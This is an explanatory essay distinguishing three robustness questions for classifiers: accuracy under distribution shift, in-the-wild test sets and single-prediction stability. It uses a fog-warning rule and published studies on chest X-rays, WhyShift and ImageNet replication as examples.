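# Distribution shift, testing in the wild and noise in a single input: how three questions about classifier robustness differ

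## Three questions about whether a classifier can be trusted

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes a set of measurements and returns one class from a fixed list. Lenders use classifiers to estimate which applicants will default, hospitals use them to look for pneumonia in X-rays, and an airport might use one to predict fog. A classifier is usually called robust if it keeps working when its circumstances change. But circumstances can change in very different ways, and evidence that a classifier withstands one kind of change may not be evidence that it withstands another.

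### A rule for fog

The measurements that go into a classifier are its features. The features of one case together make up an input, written x, and the class that the classifier returns is f(x). A small example needs only two features: the air temperature and the dew point, which is the temperature to which air must cool before its water vapour starts to condense. When the two are close together the air is nearly saturated and fog becomes likely. So take a rule that warns of fog whenever the gap between air temperature and dew point is below 2.0 °C. With air at 9.0 °C and a dew point of 7.1 °C, the gap is 1.9 °C and the rule gives a warning. With a dew point of 4.0 °C, the gap is 5.0 °C and it gives none. (The figure of 2.0 °C is an illustration, not a forecasting standard.)

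Every possible input to this rule is a point on a plane, with air temperature on one axis and dew point on the other. The rule divides the plane along the straight line where the gap is exactly 2.0 °C. This line is the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the predicted class changes. A classifier with ten features has a boundary in ten-dimensional space, and in most learned classifiers the boundary bends, but each input still falls on one side of the boundary, at some distance from it.

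A forecaster could write the fog rule by hand, but more often a learning algorithm chooses the threshold from a training set, a collection of past cases. Each case has a label that gives the right answer, here whether there was fog in that hour. The algorithm can overfit, meaning that it learns accidental patterns in these cases along with the real regularities. Developers therefore judge the result on a test set of labelled cases that were not used in training.

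The most common score on a test set is accuracy, the share of cases in which the predicted class matches the label. If the rule is right in 950 hours out of 1,000, its measured accuracy is 95%. This figure matters because it estimates the probability A = P(f(X) = Y) that the rule gives the right class Y for an input X drawn at random from the whole population of hours it serves.

Inferring a classifier's accuracy on the population from its accuracy on a sample usually relies on the assumption that training, test and future cases are all drawn independently from one distribution. Strictly, estimating A requires this only of the test and future cases. The assumption also covers the training cases because a classifier fitted to one distribution may not do well on another. Where the assumption holds, the standard error of the measured accuracy (its typical distance from A) is √(A(1 − A)/n) for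 n test cases. For a rule with a true accuracy of 95% and 1,000 test hours, that is about 0.7 percentage points.

Weather data can easily violate the independence assumption. Fog at six in the morning makes fog at seven much more likely, so 1,000 consecutive hours hold far less information than 1,000 unconnected ones. If they amounted to only 100 separate spells of weather, with every hour in a spell alike, the standard error would rise to about 2.2 points. Randomly splitting the hours between training and test sets creates a worse problem, because near-copies of the training hours land in the test set and inflate the score. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, faced this problem with a neural network that uses ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at the airport of Graz, Austria, is below 10 km. They split their hourly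 data into repeating blocks of two weeks for training, one week for validation (data for choosing between versions of a model) and one week for testing. The blocks reduce leakage between neighbouring hours, but every test week still fell in 2022, the same year as the training data.

Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide differences in how a classifier performs on different kinds of input. If fog occurs in 5% of hours, a rule that never warns of fog is right 95% of the time but useless to a pilot. Developers therefore also report how often a classifier raises false alarms and how often it misses real cases. Or suppose that 900 of the 1,000 test hours lie well away from the decision boundary and the rule gets 890 of them right, while 100 lie close to it and the rule gets 60 right. The overall accuracy is still 95%, but that figure is a poor guide to how much to trust a warning issued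 near the boundary, at a gap of 1.9 °C.

### What would count as an answer

Someone about to rely on the fog rule could reasonably ask three questions. Will it be as accurate at another airport or in another year? Did its makers test it on readings like those it will get in use? Would today's warning change if today's reading were slightly wrong?

The first case is the other airport, which may have more or less fog and different usual temperatures. The relation between the gap and the fog may also differ. For example, in smoky air, visibility can drop while the gap is still wide. Such differences between training and deployment are called distribution shift. Measuring the rule's accuracy at the new airport requires labelled data from the new population, meaning readings taken there together with a record of whether fog formed. The readings alone can show that the new airport is colder or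 damper, but they can't show how accurate the rule is there, because two airports with identical readings can have fog on different days, so the rule can be accurate at one and poor at the other.

Testing how a classifier will perform next year is harder still, because next year's labels don't exist yet. The closest substitute is to train on some past years and test on a later one. This gives decent evidence, but only about a change that has already happened, and next year may differ more from the earlier data than the test year did.

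A classifier can score well on a test set and still do badly on other data. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays whose predictive performance came from confounding information, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Using the hooks will raise the model's score on any test set that also contains them. Testing the model on labelled X-rays from a hospital whose images lack the hooks would expose the problem.

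The question about testing concerns how a score was obtained. Suppose the makers of the fog rule tested it only on daytime hours, because that was when staff were around to note the visibility. The reported 95% is then a good estimate of accuracy by day, but it gives little idea of accuracy at night, when fog often forms. This is true even though neither the airport nor its climate has changed. Testing on 100,000 daytime hours would only make the daytime estimate more precise, and no calculation on the daytime scores would reveal how accuracy differs at night. To judge what the score covers, one has to know the sampling procedure: which hours could have entered the test set, with what probability, and what the testers did with problem hours, such as those with a missing reading.

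NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter in the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly calls for test sets that are "representative of conditions of expected use" and for details of the test method alongside the accuracy figure. Another of the cases that Freiesleben and Grote collect shows what can happen without such a test set. A model for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, had performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during its development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. Freiesleben and Grote rightly class this as a distribution shift, but it was also an avoidable failure of sampling, since a test set gathered in such clinics beforehand would have included badly lit images. When testers can already reach the population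 on which a classifier will be used, they can answer both the question about a new place and the question about the test with one well-drawn sample.

The question about today's warning is whether a small error in the input would change this one prediction. The air temperature reads 9.0 °C and the dew point 7.1 °C, a gap of 1.9 °C. If the thermometer is reading 0.2 °C too low, the true gap is 2.1 °C and a perfect instrument would have produced no warning. Had the gap been 0.4 °C, the same error would have made no difference. Accuracy figures from other hours don't distinguish these two cases very well. Even when testers break the figures down by distance from the boundary, each figure is still an average over a group of hours, and it measures how often the rule is right rather than whether a particular prediction would survive a small error.

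Answering this question requires a model of the sensor's error that covers how large the errors are, how often the larger ones occur, and whether the thermometer is less accurate in the cold. Scher and Trügler point out that a temperature sensor's noise may differ between high and low temperatures, and that some measurements have hard limits, such as a percentage that must stay between 0 and 100. They add that building such a model takes expert knowledge of the application. It also matters whether errors in different features are correlated. If the thermometer and the dew-point sensor both read 0.3 °C too high, the gap is still exactly right and the warning stands, but if one reads 0.3 °C too high and the other 0.3 °C too low, the gap is off by 0.6 °C.

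Measurement noise is random error in the recorded value of an input, independent from one case to the next. Systematic error is error common to many inputs, such as the constant offset of a badly calibrated thermometer. The flip probability of a prediction is the probability that noise in its input changes the predicted class, and prediction stability is one minus that probability.

Measuring stability does not require knowing whether there was fog, because it only compares the class predicted for the recorded reading with the class predicted for nearby readings. It does not require training data either. Scher and Trügler start from a finished classifier and remark that it could even be hand-coded, like the fog rule. This makes stability easier to study in one respect, but it also limits the value of stability, since a rule that warned of fog in every hour of the year would be perfectly stable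 but wrong in every clear hour.

### One word for all of it

Researchers and standards bodies have used "robustness" inconsistently for each of these matters. Freiesleben and Grote found no entry for the word in the indexes of three influential machine-learning textbooks, although it is common in the research literature. They propose that robustness always relates a target, which should stay stable, to a modifier, which changes. A complete claim also has to state how far the modifier may change and how much change in the target is tolerable. A model that supports doctors' decisions should get less leeway than one that catches e-mails from fraudulent academic publishers.

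The scheme helps separate two concerns about the fog rule. If the concern is how the rule will do at another airport, the target is its accuracy and the modifier is the population of hours. If the concern is a faulty reading, the target is a single predicted class and the modifier is the error in a single input. Someone who calls the rule "robust" without naming the target and modifier could mean either. The scheme fits the question about the test set less well, because that question is whether a test score is good evidence, not whether something stays stable.

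Some official usage has tried to separate these questions with two words, "reliability" and "robustness". Scher and Trügler use "robustness" for the stability of single predictions, but they acknowledge that others reserve it for how well a model works in other settings and use "reliability" for sensitivity to small changes in the input. They cite a draft of NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), in which a model is reliable if small changes in its input do not change its output and if it is free from measurement bias. Reliability therefore covers both noise and systematic error. A model is robust if it applies to settings beyond those of its training. The draft attributes threats to robustness partly to how developers sampled their training and test data, so robustness covers both the question about testing and the question about new populations. Deliberate attacks come under a separate heading,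 resilience or security.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) does not keep that division. It takes its definitions from an international standard, under which reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness, now treated as a synonym for generalizability, means maintaining a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, and its definition no longer includes small changes in the input. The wording may change again, since a revision is in progress, according to a notice on the framework. The changes mentioned there, which the White House requested in July 2025, concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not these definitions. In a draft standard on neural networks, ISO/IEC relate the two terms differently, referring to a quality model that makes robustness a part of reliability.

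So a certificate that describes a classifier as robust or reliable is not very informative unless it defines the term. Narrower terms are clearer: "accuracy under distribution shift" for the question about the other airport, "in-the-wild test set" for test data gathered from real conditions of use, and "prediction stability" for the question about today's warning. Scher and Trügler call prediction stability "real-world-robustness". They argue that it differs from robustness to distribution shift because research on shift judges whole classifiers, while they judge single predictions. The section "Does the distinction hold?" tests that argument.

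## How the population can change between training and use

The population that a classifier serves is a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input x and label y. For the fog rule, it covers how often each pair of temperature and dew point occurs and how often fog occurs with that pair. Distribution shift can be almost any change in p(x, y), so it helps to ask which part has changed.

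### Splitting the joint distribution

There are two ways to break p(x, y) into factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

We can factor the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y as p(x)p(y | x), which corresponds to drawing an input and then a label for it, or as p(y)p(x | y), which corresponds to drawing a label and then an input with that label. Both factorings describe the same population, but they suggest different ways for it to change.

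In covariate shift, the distribution of the features (or covariates), p(x), changes and p(y|x) stays the same. A colder airport has more hours near freezing, but an hour with a given reading is as likely to be foggy there as at the old airport. In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. The new airport might have twice as many foggy hours, with the readings in those hours distributed as they were at the old one. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same reading now implies a different probability of fog.

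Label shift usually changes p(y|x) as well, so these categories overlap. Suppose a medical test catches 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). If half of 1,000 patients are ill, the test gives 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are ill, it gives 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, and precision drops to 50%. The probability of disease given a positive result has changed, although neither the test nor the disease has. Unlike other changes in p(y|x), this one follows from the class frequencies alone. The odds of being ill before the test fell from 1:1 to 1:9, so the odds after a positive result fell by the same factor, from 9:1 to 1:1.

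None of this shows in the accuracy, which is 90% in both populations because the test does equally well on the ill and the healthy. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 93.5% as the disease became rarer, while precision fell from 94% to 64%. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with three classes in which changing the class frequencies moved average accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, whereas adding noise to the inputs lowered it by about 2 points at one level and caused severe failures at a higher one. This result does not show that label shift is harmless, because accuracy may not show the harm.

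Papers also differ in how they use the terms. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) uses "covariate shift" for any change in p(x), whether or not p(y|x) changes. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (Tran, Said et al., 2025) uses it only where the class frequencies also stay the same. Readers therefore need to check a paper's definition when interpreting its results on "covariate shift".

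### Changing the mix of groups

Many populations consist of groups, such as day and night hours or the patients of different hospitals. Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of these groups. If group g makes up a share π(g) of the population and the classifier's accuracy within it is A(g), overall accuracy is the sum of π(g)A(g) over the groups.

Suppose the fog rule is right in 95% of daytime hours and 70% of night hours. On a mix of 90% day and 10% night, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. On a mix of 40% day and 60% night, it is 80%. The loss of 12.5 points is the 50-point increase in the share of night hours times the 25-point difference in accuracy between day and night. A rule with 85% accuracy in both groups would have the same accuracy on any mix. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*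 (2026) gives a general version of this result, in which the effect depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups differ in risk, and whether the movement is towards the harder groups.

Whether this counts as covariate shift depends on the classifier's features. If time of day is one of them, more night hours change only p(x). If it is missing, and a given gap between temperature and dew point means fog more often at night, more night hours will change p(y|x) for the recorded features. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) likewise points out that a changed mix of groups can break the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift.

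A new mix of day and night hours cannot explain every change. Suppose that, at a gap of 3 °C, visibility is poor in 5% of daytime hours and 10% of night hours. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two, so any mix gives between 5% and 10%. If smoke from burning fields near another airport makes visibility poor in 40% of the hours with that gap, the relation between reading and label must have changed within at least one of the groups. The fog rule, which gives no warning at 3 °C, would be wrong in at most 10% of these hours at the first airport but in 40% at the second.

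### Reweighting the old data

If p(y|x) has stayed the same, a developer can use old labelled cases to estimate accuracy in the new population. The trick is to count each old case in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. The weight of a case with input x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

To see why this works, let a(x) be the probability that the classifier is right at x. Accuracy in the new population is the sum of p_new(x)a(x) over all inputs. This equals the sum of p_old(x)w(x)a(x), a weighted average over the old population, where the developer has labels. The same a(x) applies to both populations because it depends only on the classifier and on p(y|x), and covariate shift changes neither. The method is called importance weighting, and the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed its use in training in 2000.

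Suppose the old airport supplies 1,000 labelled hours, 900 by day (855 classified correctly) and 100 by night (70 classified correctly), and the time of day is a feature. For the 40/60 mix, each daytime hour gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and each night hour gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. The weighted number of correct predictions is 380 + 420 = 800, which gives the 80% calculated above. But this estimate depends heavily on only 100 night hours. Even if all the hours are independent, its standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the unweighted accuracy.

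Developers seldom know p_new(x) and p_old(x), but they can estimate their ratio without new labels. They pool equal numbers of old and new inputs and train a second classifier to predict which population each input came from. If this classifier gives a night hour a 6/7 probability of being new, the weight is 6/7 divided by 1/7, which is 6 again. Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead and equal p_new(y)/p_old(y).

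The same weights can be used in training, so that errors on newly common inputs count more, but this doesn't always help. Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3*, a set of university slides, that if the family of models contains the true relation between input and label, the model with the lowest expected log loss in the old population also has the lowest in the new one. Log loss penalizes the probability that a model gives to the wrong answer. Weighting matters when the family is too simple to contain the true relation. For example, a straight line can't fit a curved relation everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits badly.

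Importance weighting fails when the new population contains inputs that never occurred in the old one. If all 1,000 labelled hours fall in the daytime, the weight for a night hour is 0.6/0, and there is no night hour to apply it to. The daytime hours still show that the rule is right 95% of the time by day. Its accuracy at the new airport could therefore be anything from 38%, if every night prediction is wrong, to 98%, if every one is right. Having very few such inputs is almost as bad. If just one of the 1,000 hours were at night, it would have a weight of 600, and the estimate would depend mostly on whether the rule was right for that hour.

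Malware detection shows how much a classifier's performance can drop on unfamiliar cases. Tran and colleagues note that Android malware classifiers reach over 94% accuracy on a standard test split, but their performance falls by up to 45% on previously unseen variants.

### A limit on the error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. Their result covers problems with two classes and a fixed family of classifiers, such as all fog rules that give a warning below some threshold. Let S be the old (source) population, T the new (target) population, and ε the error rate, which is one minus accuracy. Then every classifier h in the family satisfies

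ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The term ε_S(h) is the error in the old population, which ordinary testing estimates.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the two populations are spread over the inputs, counting only differences that change how often two rules from this family disagree. Two fog rules with thresholds of 1 °C and 4 °C disagree in exactly the hours when the gap is between 1 and 4 °C. Suppose such hours make up 10% of the old population and 22% of the new one, a difference of 12 percentage points. If no other pair of thresholds gives a larger difference, then ½d is 12 percentage points.

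The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It is small only if one classifier works well on both populations. With an old error of 5% and a λ of 4%, the new error is at most 5 + 12 + 4 = 21%, though it may be far lower.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. In the new population, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most ½d higher than in the old population. In the old population they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound. When developers estimate d from samples, the bound needs another term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

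Estimating d takes no labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. But λ depends on the labels in both populations, so concept shift can increase it without changing d. Suppose a new airport has exactly the same readings as the old one, but every label is reversed. The divergence is zero, yet a rule with a 5% error at the old airport has a 95% error at the new one. λ is then 100%, and the bound is useless. The readings alone cannot reveal the problem, since p(x) is compatible with any p(y|x). Ben-David and colleagues expect the labelling rules to differ little in practice. That may be reasonable for spam, their opening example, but checking it requires collecting labels.

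One way to look for concept shift uses labels from both populations. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains one classifier to guess which dataset a case came from using the input x, and another using both x and the label y. Under covariate shift, the label adds nothing once the input is known, so if the label improves the guess, p(y|x) must differ between the datasets. Of the ten measures Oda compared on 202 pairs of datasets, only this one and one other separated concept shift from covariate shift perfectly.

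Even with labels, the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when the populations don't overlap, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows. If one airport never gets colder than −5 °C and the other never gets warmer than −10 °C, there is no shared reading at which to compare their labels. The paper's alternative measure pairs old cases with new ones, mostly close neighbours, and compares the labels within each pair. One can estimate it from labelled samples, but its value depends on how one measures distance between inputs. The accompanying bound on error also requires the classifier's output to change gradually with its input. A model that outputs a probability of fog may meet this requirement, but the fog rule does not, because it jumps from no warning to a warning at 2.0 °C.

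### Shortcuts

A classifier may do badly in a new population because it learned a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanied the label in the training data but isn't reliably connected to it. The hooks in the pneumonia X-rays were a shortcut. Chest X-rays have become the standard example, partly because hospitals leave so many traces in their images.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random case with pneumonia than to a random case without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

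Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could recognize the hospital in more than 99.9% of these images, partly from metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient. The jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so a good part of its 0.931 on the two sources together came from telling the hospitals apart.

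To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC was 0.641. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain. It is much clearer that the gain on pooled data did not carry over to Indiana. Shortcuts may not fully explain the original drop, though. The labelling software for Mount Sinai counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so the label did not mean quite the same thing at each site.

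DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied an even more extreme case. Several developers had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Reweighting can't repair such data, because the first collection has no negative images to weight more heavily. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks this way, the networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

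DeGrave and colleagues then tried to rule out concept shift. Many of the positive training images came from figures in scientific articles, which probably showed obvious disease, while the positive labels in the other dataset came from laboratory tests. They relabelled that other dataset, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the drop in performance remained. They also took the markers that show the left or right side of the body and swapped them between positive and negative images. This changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size, which is direct evidence that the networks used the markers.

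However, a good result at another hospital would not have shown that these networks avoided shortcuts, because some shortcuts, including the patient's position in the image, worked in both datasets. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting accuracy in a new population without labels and found a similar problem. The methods failed on subpopulation shifts with strong spurious correlations (associations like the one between hospital and pneumonia), but not on groups without them.

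### Which changes occur in practice

For tabular data (rows of recorded features, as in a census), the best evidence comes from WhyShift, a benchmark that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). It contains five datasets, which cover income, residential moves, health insurance, taxi rides and road accidents. They compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 model configurations, mostly training on data from one place and testing on data from another.

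To find out what caused each drop in accuracy, they used the method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023). It measures performance four times: on the old cases, on old cases reweighted towards inputs common to both populations, on new cases reweighted to match, and on all the new cases. The second and third measurements use the same distribution of inputs but different labels, so any loss between them comes from a change in p(y|x). Losses between the first and second, or the third and fourth, come from a change in p(x).

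In 87.2% of the 169 pairs of populations with a drop of more than 8 points, changes in p(y|x) accounted for over half of the drop. (The paper's introduction gives this share as 80%.) Liu and colleagues had to create a strong covariate shift themselves, by changing the proportions of younger and older Californians. The method attributed none of the resulting 11.2-point drop to p(y|x), which is some evidence that it can distinguish covariate shift from changes in p(y|x). The 87.2% figure may not hold for other data, since three of the five datasets come from a single US census survey. But importance weighting assumes a constant p(y|x), so it would not have addressed most of the drop in most of these pairs.

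A model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 shows how p(y|x) can change. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico than in California. The data did not include English proficiency, which may affect earnings differently in a mainly Spanish-speaking economy. When Liu and colleagues added it as a feature, the gap shrank to 2.1 points. The same feature made no significant difference in South Dakota.

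So concept shift depends partly on which features someone chose to record, as with the fog rule and the missing time of day. Reddy and colleagues make the general point that if a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the labels, a change in its distribution can change p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) at once, even though the relation between inputs and labels is constant for each of its values. This is probably less of a problem for images. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) points out that people label pictures fairly consistently, whereas tables often lack variables that matter.

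Changes in the mix of groups have a large benchmark of their own. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They distinguish four basic types of subpopulation shift, and a dataset can combine several:

| Type | What is wrong with the training data |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An irrelevant attribute goes with the label, but not in the test data |
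| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer than others |
| Class imbalance | Some classes are much rarer than others |
| Attribute generalization | Some attributes in the test data never occur |

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is a common test of spurious correlation. The task is to recognize blond hair, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that models tend to use gender as a clue because the data contain very few blond men. Average accuracy hides the resulting errors, so Yang and colleagues mainly report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. With ordinary training, it was 57.6% on CelebA.

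The specialized algorithms brought consistent gains for spurious correlation and class imbalance, little for attribute imbalance and none overall for attribute generalization. The algorithm with the best average retrains only the last part of a network on balanced data. It raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8% on one set of chest X-rays, but on Living17, an image dataset that tests attribute generalization, accuracy for the worst group fell from 27.7% to 26.3%. Balancing can give more influence to rare cases but can't help with cases absent from the training data, which is much the same obstacle as the lack of overlap in importance weighting.

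Across the models, higher worst-group accuracy also tended to go with lower worst-case precision, so a model that misses fewer patients in its weakest group may raise more false alarms. Protecting the weakest group against a change in its size does not protect it against a change in its make-up. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method with excellent worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA data lost about 34.7% when the distribution within the minority group shifted.

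*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a procedure for finding such groups after deployment. It splits a loss of performance into a part due to a change in p(x) and a part due to a change in p(y|x), then checks each part for subgroups with an especially large decline. An expert has to decide beforehand the smallest subgroup and the smallest decline worth finding.

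## What makes a test set "in the wild"

An in-the-wild test set consists of data collected in real use, not altered by computer or staged in a laboratory. The term describes how the data were collected, whereas distribution shift is a difference between the test data and the training data. The two often occur together, because data from real use tend to differ from the data the developers had available, but either can occur without the other.

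A test set can easily have distribution shift without being in the wild. A program can add grain, blur or artificial snow to ordinary photographs, as in the benchmark ImageNet-C. The altered pictures then have a different p(x) from the clean photographs the classifier was trained on, although no camera took them.

Test data can be collected in the wild without any distribution shift. Suppose the makers of the fog rule record two years of readings from the airport's working instruments, train on a random half of the weeks and test on the other half. Real weather and real sensors produced every test case, but the test weeks come from the same population as the training weeks, so a bad score would show that the rule is poor, not that the population has changed. A field trial of the finished rule at the same airport would be the same kind of test if the weather and instruments stayed much the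 same.

As with the test on daytime hours, what the score covers depends on which population the testers had in mind, how they picked cases from it, where the labels came from and which cases they threw away. At the airport, the population might be all hours of the year or only those when aircraft land. The fog labels might come from an observer judging by eye or from an instrument that measures visibility.

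These questions have fairly clear answers at an airport because the rule has a specific purpose. Much of the research on testing in the wild uses photographs from the internet, where nobody has said exactly what the classifier is for.

### Photographs from the internet

Some early test images for object recognition came from laboratories. COIL-100, for example, shows a hundred household objects against a black background. Researchers later turned to the internet for pictures closer to what people actually see, and Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, checked how well this had worked. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset an image came from. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. (Ben-David and colleagues use the same trick to estimate the divergence between two populations.)

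Part of the explanation is that the datasets cover different subjects, such as streets or countryside. But a classifier could also identify the source dataset for 61% of pictures cropped to show only a car, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five datasets. Caltech-101 had mostly side views of cars, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

Torralba and Efros then trained classifiers to find cars or people using each of six datasets, and tested every classifier on all six. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when it ranks the images that contain the object above those that don't. For cars, the average score was 53.4 out of 100 when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and 27.5 when they came from different ones.

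Comparing a classifier's scores on different test sets mixes the effect of unfamiliar data with differences in difficulty. The classifier trained to find people in ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and an average of 33.9 on the other five datasets. The average is higher because two of those datasets are easy, and it scored 76.7 and 61.0 on them. A fairer comparison keeps the test images the same and varies the training data. On ImageNet's test images, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 and the five trained on other datasets averaged 13.1, so training on other data did lower the score. The scores are out of date because the methods predate modern neural networks, but the same problem comes up in later benchmarks.

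The causes that Torralba and Efros suggest mostly concern sampling. Curators favor some kinds of scene, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, and annotators disagree about categories such as "grass" and "lawn". A less obvious cause is the choice of pictures without the object. A car detector needs examples of things that aren't cars, and any dataset has only a tiny sample of those. When Torralba and Efros replaced each dataset's own negative examples with a pool from all six, performance fell by about 20% on three popular datasets. A detector can therefore do well on a dataset partly because the dataset lacks the things it would mistake for a car.

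They also point out that nobody can measure a dataset's bias relative to the visual world as a whole, because that would require another dataset, which could be biased too. That seems right for a population as vague as the visual world. The problem is much smaller for the camera at one car park, since a tester can draw a random sample of its frames and label them all.

### Collecting ImageNet a second time

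The standard version of ImageNet is a collection of labelled web photographs in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 is a smaller collection of tiny images in ten categories. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on the same test images for almost a decade, so high scores might partly have reflected adaptation to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to find out by drawing new images from the same population. They went back to the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and, for ImageNet, used only photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. They collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

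Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model at the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

To see what could cause such a drop, let A_old and A_new be a model's measured accuracy on the two test sets, and let P_old and P_new be its true accuracy in the populations behind them. Then

A_old − A_new = (A_old − P_old) + (P_old − P_new) + (P_new − A_new).

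The last term is sampling error, which is at most about 1 point with 10,000 images. The first term includes any effect of tuning models to the old test images. If that effect had grown over the years, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount. But they mainly suspected the middle term, a difference between the two populations, even though they had worked hard to avoid one.

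They traced this difference to the way people choose the images. The makers of ImageNet had shown candidate pictures to crowd workers and kept those that a convincing majority matched to the category. Recht and colleagues repeated this step and recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it. They then used three different rules to build ImageNet test sets from a single pool of candidates:

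| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies found in the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most often selected in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels. Even so, the seemingly minor data-cleaning choice of how much agreement to require on a picture's label changed average accuracy by 14 points. That is about as large as the spread between the neural networks they tested, excluding the oldest and weakest. Requiring agreement removes confusing pictures, so the resulting accuracy applies only to pictures that people find easy to name.

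The matching rule should have produced a test about as hard as the original, whose average selection frequency was 0.71. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it probably didn't, using an analogy with two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match the rigged pile, picks out the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but in the next ten flips they will average only five heads.

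Selection frequencies based on about ten workers are also noisy. The Flickr candidates had not yet been filtered, so on the whole they were harder to recognize than the ImageNet images. If seven out of ten workers selected a Flickr image, that frequency is more likely to be too high than the same frequency for an ImageNet image. Matching the recorded frequencies therefore yields new images whose true frequencies are lower than those of the ImageNet images. The errors for any given image average out to zero, but choosing images by their noisy scores turns random error into a systematic difference between the test sets.

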